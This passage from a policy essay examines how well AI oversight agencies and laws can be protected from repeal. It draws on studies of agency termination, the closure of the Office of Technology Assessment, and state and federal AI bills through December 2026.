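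Congress still has some options. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority of them to approve a decision. Suppose the example Act allowed at most three of the regulator's five members to come from one party and required four votes to exempt a model from testing. The president could dismiss the members from the other party but could not grant an exemption without replacing at least one of them, and the Senate would have to confirm the replacement. (The president might find a nominal member of the other party who was happy to oblige.)

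Rules like these also make it easier to stop an agency from working. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members for most important decisions and has gone without four for months at a time. If an AI testing law lets developers release a model after 90 days without an answer, every model can be released after that wait when the board is empty. If the law requires written approval instead, an empty board blocks every new model, and the developers themselves will press the president to fill the seats.

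*Slaughter* also left room for offices that only investigate and inform, because the court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such an office could test models and publish the results free of the president's control, but it couldn't order anyone to hold back a release. Congress once had such an office for technology, but its history is discouraging.

### An office with a statute and no money

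Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early indications of the benefits and harms of new technologies (Sargent 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both houses sat on its board. Congress already had auditors and a research service that answered legislators' questions quickly, but *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own history, describes OTA's studies as deeper and more technical than theirs.

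Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress itself. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over much of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment. Closing the office saved about $22 million a year, when the federal government spent about $1.5 trillion. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office*, from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic".

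Amo Houghton, the Republican chairman of the office's board, fought to keep the office open. *In Memoriam* (1995), his tribute to the office, records that board members from both parties worked to save it until the final negotiations between the two houses. They proposed amendments in both houses to fund it, but the office closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the Act of 1972, so the office "still exists in statute", as Graves and Schuman (2019) point out in *Fact Sheet*, but it has no staff or budget. Its opponents only had to leave its funding out of the annual spending bill for Congress. Senators could have filibustered a separate repeal bill, but the office's supporters couldn't block the spending bill without cutting off everybody else's money too.

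A surviving statute makes revival easier, since Congress would only have to provide funds. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart the office, but the final budget left the money out. By then the Government Accountability Office had taken on part of the old office's function, which weakened the case for restoring it. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Because of this work, the reviewers Congress commissioned to study its need for technical advice did not evaluate bringing back the old office, according to the Congressional Research Service.

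Over its 23 years, the office had produced respected studies and gained supporters in both parties. But its direct users were the legislators who voted on its budget. Its findings imposed no requirements, so no company had spent money to comply with them, and few voters had heard of the office. The same Republican majority wanted to abolish the US Geological Survey, which survived, probably partly because states, builders and water companies relied on its maps and measurements.

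### How long agencies and policies last

Single cases can support almost any view about how durable agencies are, so researchers have tried counting how many survive. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Kaufman concluded that agencies lasted very well, though they were not immortal.

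Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a much gloomier result. He took 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, using the official *United States Government Manual*, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. (His paper gives this as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly, summarising it, has the correct figure of 59.)

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his sample. An agency that began in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither of his lists, so he missed short-lived agencies like it. Of the 421 different agencies on his lists, 246 were only on the second, so they had survived by definition. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more exposed to termination.

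Lewis's definition has the opposite effect. He counted an agency as terminated if it closed completely, or if its name, location and functions changed while some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties. A regulator's supporters might find that tolerable or disastrous, depending on who ran the new board. Lewis also counted the Office of Technology Assessment as terminated, although its statute was still in force.

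Lewis then estimated what raised the risk that an agency would end in a given year, provided it had lasted until then. The risk was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. The risk was highest, more than tripling, when one party had held both at the agency's creation and the other party later held both. Agencies based in statute were about half as likely to end as those a president had created by order.

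Spending programmes show a similar pattern. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress regularly cut and eliminated programmes, and did so more often when its party balance had shifted since it created them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that, by their estimate, a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. That compounds to a 34 to 40 per cent chance over the decade.

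Programmes are less likely to be ended in their later years, but this doesn't show that they gain strength as they age. If half of all programmes were weak and half were strong from the start, most of the weak ones would disappear in the first decade, and the average survivor would be stronger even though no programme had changed. Supporters of a new AI regulator therefore can't assume that it will be safe once it has lasted ten years.

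Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, avoided part of this problem by studying more than 800 US state policies decided in close referendums since 1900. The study's abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Measures that passed with 51 per cent should be much like measures that failed with 49, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote itself. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed.

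That is a large effect, and it seems to contradict Lewis. But Freitas-Groff counted policies, and governments often keep a policy when they move it to another agency. He also tested whether a version of the policy was in force, and a law can be in force even if almost nobody enforces it.

His explanation fits poorly with theories of policy feedback, because he found no evidence that people changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies created their own support. Declining attention fits his data best. Referendums take place when interest in a subject is unusually high, and afterwards most voters and politicians move on, so nobody gets round to removing the policy. The result suggests that more laws survive through neglect than through loyalty, although an average over hundreds of policies could conceal some that did create strong defenders, as Social Security did.

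Neglect is unlikely to do much to keep AI oversight laws in place. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and a law that lets officials delay some of the most valuable products in the world will attract a great deal. He also found signs that failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so losing the first vote may set supporters back less there than in a state referendum.

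None of these studies measures whether an agency does its job. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) argues that politicians hesitate to close an agency because the decision is irreversible and a replacement is expensive. An ineffective agency can therefore last for years, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did before Washington Mutual collapsed. An AI regulator that approved every model after a brief review of its paperwork would face little opposition, so it might last longer than an effective one.

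### Who might defend the example Act's regulator

The example Act is imaginary, so any list of its defenders is an inference from how other industries have behaved.

Developers that comply are the most powerful potential defenders. They might prefer a rule they already know how to follow, especially if it keeps out competitors who can't afford to comply. The mercury case is only a partial guide, because a filter stays on the chimney for decades once a power company has paid for it. A developer has to pay for new tests with every new model, so repeal would save it money every year. The Act would create more support if it also required lasting investments, such as secure test facilities. Industries can also split. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep cutting car emissions while the Trump administration weakened the federal rules, but General Motors and Toyota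 sided with the administration in court.

Testing laboratories and auditors would have the clearest interest in keeping the Act, because it would supply their income. Accountants gained similar work in 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by requiring auditors to examine listed companies' financial controls. That duty survives for large companies, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller ones, which had complained about the cost. Auditors also benefit more from the number of tests than from their quality, so they might fight hard to keep a long checklist even if it catches nothing.

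Insurers might want the test results to price policies that cover harm caused by AI. In the nineteenth century, American insurers paid for inspections of boilers and electrical equipment for much the same reason. But today's insurers could commission their own tests or refuse to cover AI, and either way they would have little reason to spend political effort defending a public regulator.

Hospitals, banks and other buyers of AI may be more promising defenders. The Act could give them some protection from lawsuits if they followed the instructions for a model that had passed the Act's tests. Repeal would then expose thousands of organisations, in every congressional district, to new legal risks. However, some careless buyers would escape liability, and people injured by a tested model might find it harder to get compensation.

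These groups would face opponents with far more at stake. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $12 billion a year, and the regulator's annual budget is $200 million. A month's delay would cost the developer about $1 billion, five times that budget. The testing laboratories would earn only part of the budget, so they couldn't hope to outspend the developer. Quick tests with a firm deadline would do more for the regulator's survival than another trade association, because they would reduce what developers gain from repeal.

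Timing also matters, because developers would have lawyers and lobbyists at work before the Act passed, while laboratories, insurers and hospitals would take years to build anything that depends on it. If the drafters have to choose, they should start with a few tests within months rather than wait several years for a complete system, and give buyers their legal protection from the first day.

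## How well AI laws and bills are protected from repeal

The first broad federal attempt to oversee AI in the United States lasted less than 15 months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Revoking it took only the president's signature, so senators who supported the order could not use a filibuster to protect it.

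The Commerce Department had also set up a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, again without a statute. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a turn away from regulation, towards voluntary standards and national security. That February, British ministers had likewise renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. Ministers promised in 2024 to make the institute independent by statute, but no Act has followed.

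Neither government closed its institute, though both could have done so without a vote. Governments that disliked regulation still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The lack of a statute had more effect on the institutes' purpose, which ministers could change by press release.

Much of the federal oversight in place in late 2026 is just as easy to cancel. Days before the first big House bill appeared in June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration was in effect requiring approval before release. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The next president could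 end all this as quickly as Trump ended Biden's order.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Colorado passed statutes, but none of the three requires a special procedure for repeal.

California's SB 53 has held up best so far. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators can amend it by a simple majority with the governor's signature, and it lacks the limits on amendment that protect the state's privacy law, Proposition 24. It may be safe mainly because it requires little of developers. It gives no official the power to stop the release of a model, and Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

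Most of the weakening of New York's RAISE Act happened before any developer had to comply with it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

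Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 never took effect. It addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe, and covered AI used in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and that August legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

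In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement by granting a joint motion, so Colorado had agreed to the pause, although McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes it as an order against the state. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the Act that summer.

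Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law no longer requires developers and users of AI to take care to avoid discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It mostly requires transparency and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

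A supermajority clause would not have saved the 2024 Act. The replacement passed by 57 votes to 6 in a House of 65 members and by 34 to 1 in a Senate of 35, enough to meet a three-quarters requirement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the original, among the replacement's sponsors. The delays probably hurt the Act more than its lack of formal protection did. They gave companies two years to lobby against duties that had not yet helped anyone. Companies had a similar chance to lobby against the Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive health plans.

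### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override these state laws with a single statute, and some members have been trying since 2025. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so he used this one to direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, threaten to withhold some broadband grants from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and ask for legislation. He singled out Colorado's Act in the order. The department's intervention four months later helped stop enforcement, although no court had decided whether the Act was constitutional.

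The request for legislation led to several drafts. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released one that she said would put the order into statute. House Democrats responded with a bill to protect the states' power to regulate AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have required large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. It would also have put CAISI into statute and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within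 hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft was similar to the state laws it would have displaced, but not identical. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk require the harm to come from a single incident, while the draft's did not. The states' larger loss would have been the power to go further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption of state law made it harmful overall as written.

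The ban on state AI laws could outlast its three-year limit, because Congress could renew it. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. It might do the same with the AI ban, because developers would have built their businesses around it and would lobby for renewal. CAISI's funding would also run out after three years, and its supporters would have to win a new vote to replace it. Developers could then offer to back the funding in exchange for a longer ban.

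Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act of July, covered fewer state laws but had no end date. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. California could have argued that SB 53 survived because its duties were already in force and therefore not "new". States could have kept their rules on child safety and on what AI their own agencies buy.

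Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. That month, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set binding federal standards and let states add to them. The coalition included both the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

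### The three bills of December 2026

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. None is law, and any still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They compare the bills as follows.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
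|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

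The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. State law would therefore also protect testing. If Congress later repealed the federal law without pre-empting the states, California's duties would still apply, and most large developers do business there.

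All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The July FRONTIER Act also let the secretary choose the head of the new office, an under secretary, without a Senate vote. Every other under secretary of commerce needs the Senate's approval, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, Congress could hardly have protected the head of the office from dismissal, but by requiring Senate approval it could have made a hostile president find a replacement whom senators would accept.

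The bills would depend on the annual budget to different degrees. Under FRONTIER, the largest developers would have to hire the testing organisations themselves, so testing could continue if Congress cut the regulator's budget. The testers would also form an industry with an interest in defending the law. But they would depend on the companies they judged, which is why the July text required them to show their independence and report their sources of funding. SAFE avoids that problem by using government evaluators, but unless the final bill gives them a separate source of money, opponents could cut their funding through an annual spending bill.

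The July FRONTIER Act had weak funding. Its sponsors' summary lists nine sections and mentions no money for the new office. But the act did protect enforcement by letting state attorneys general who opted in seek fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the transparency and testing rules. A president who disliked the law couldn't have stopped the attorneys general by telling the Justice Department to drop its own cases.

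Its power to block models was much easier to undo. A provisional order from the commerce secretary would have lapsed after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A new secretary could therefore have ended a ban by doing nothing until the order lapsed. There is still a good reason for short limits, because without them the government could keep a rival's model off the market indefinitely.

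Two other clauses in the July bill would have protected developers more than they protected oversight. The regulator could have raised the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but not lowered it. As training became more efficient, some developers would have fallen below the threshold, and only Congress could have brought them back under oversight.

The second clause tried to limit later statutes. It made the bill's own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction "unless such provision expressly refers to this section". The Supreme Court refused to enforce the same kind of requirement in *Dorsey*, so a later Congress could have overridden the clause with any clear statute. In an emergency, though, a developer could have used it to argue that an older or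 vaguer law didn't allow the government to act.

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This protection depends less on the regulator. If a later president closed the testing programme, injured people could still sue, and lawyers would have a reason to take their cases. Congress could repeal the liability rule or cap the damages, but it would have to pass a statute, because underfunding an agency wouldn't remove the liability.

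SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the delayed measures would begin on 1 January 2029, 19 days before the next president takes office. A new majority could repeal them before they had any useful effect.

Some delay may be unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that don't exist yet. Missing standards were also the main reason the EU gave for postponing much of its AI Act. A federal law could limit the danger of delay by starting with incident reports and access for inspectors, which don't need an agreed test.

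### Is time on the developers' side?

The case for entrenching AI oversight early depends on developers gaining political power faster than the public comes to want regulation. Developers have grown richer. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and it has grown since. The company spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates it thought would hold AI back.

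AI companies' influence also shows in the laws. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI released its 2026 blueprint while Congress was considering whether to override state laws. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Whether or not he is right about that draft, the mechanism is plausible. Once Congress has passed a modest law, many members will feel they have dealt with the subject, and the filibuster will make the law hard to improve.

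But developers don't all want the same thing. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Industry money may therefore partly cancel out, though the groups opposing regulation started with much more.

Public concern about AI has grown too. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but voters had many other reasons to choose them, so the result alone is weak evidence of their views on AI. Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed that in the midterms.

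The bills are better evidence of how politicians read the public mood. They became stricter between May 2025 and December 2026, even though the developers became much richer. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered three years of pre-emption in exchange for safety plans and incident reports. By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place and gave the government power to block dangerous models.

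That sequence is a reason not to entrench the first law available. If supporters of oversight had accepted the June draft and somehow protected it from amendment, they would have gained a law with duties much like those already in SB 53, and the states would have lost the power to add to them. The supporters could not have taken up the stronger bills six months later.

Waiting to pass a law could also be risky. There were several AI incidents in the spring and summer of 2026, and public attention often fades after such events, while developers usually keep their revenue and lobbyists. Supporters may never have a better chance than the next Congress. But a federal law passed before January 2029 will almost certainly need Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. Getting that support could weaken the law, but it would also leave fewer people in Washington with a reason to repeal it.
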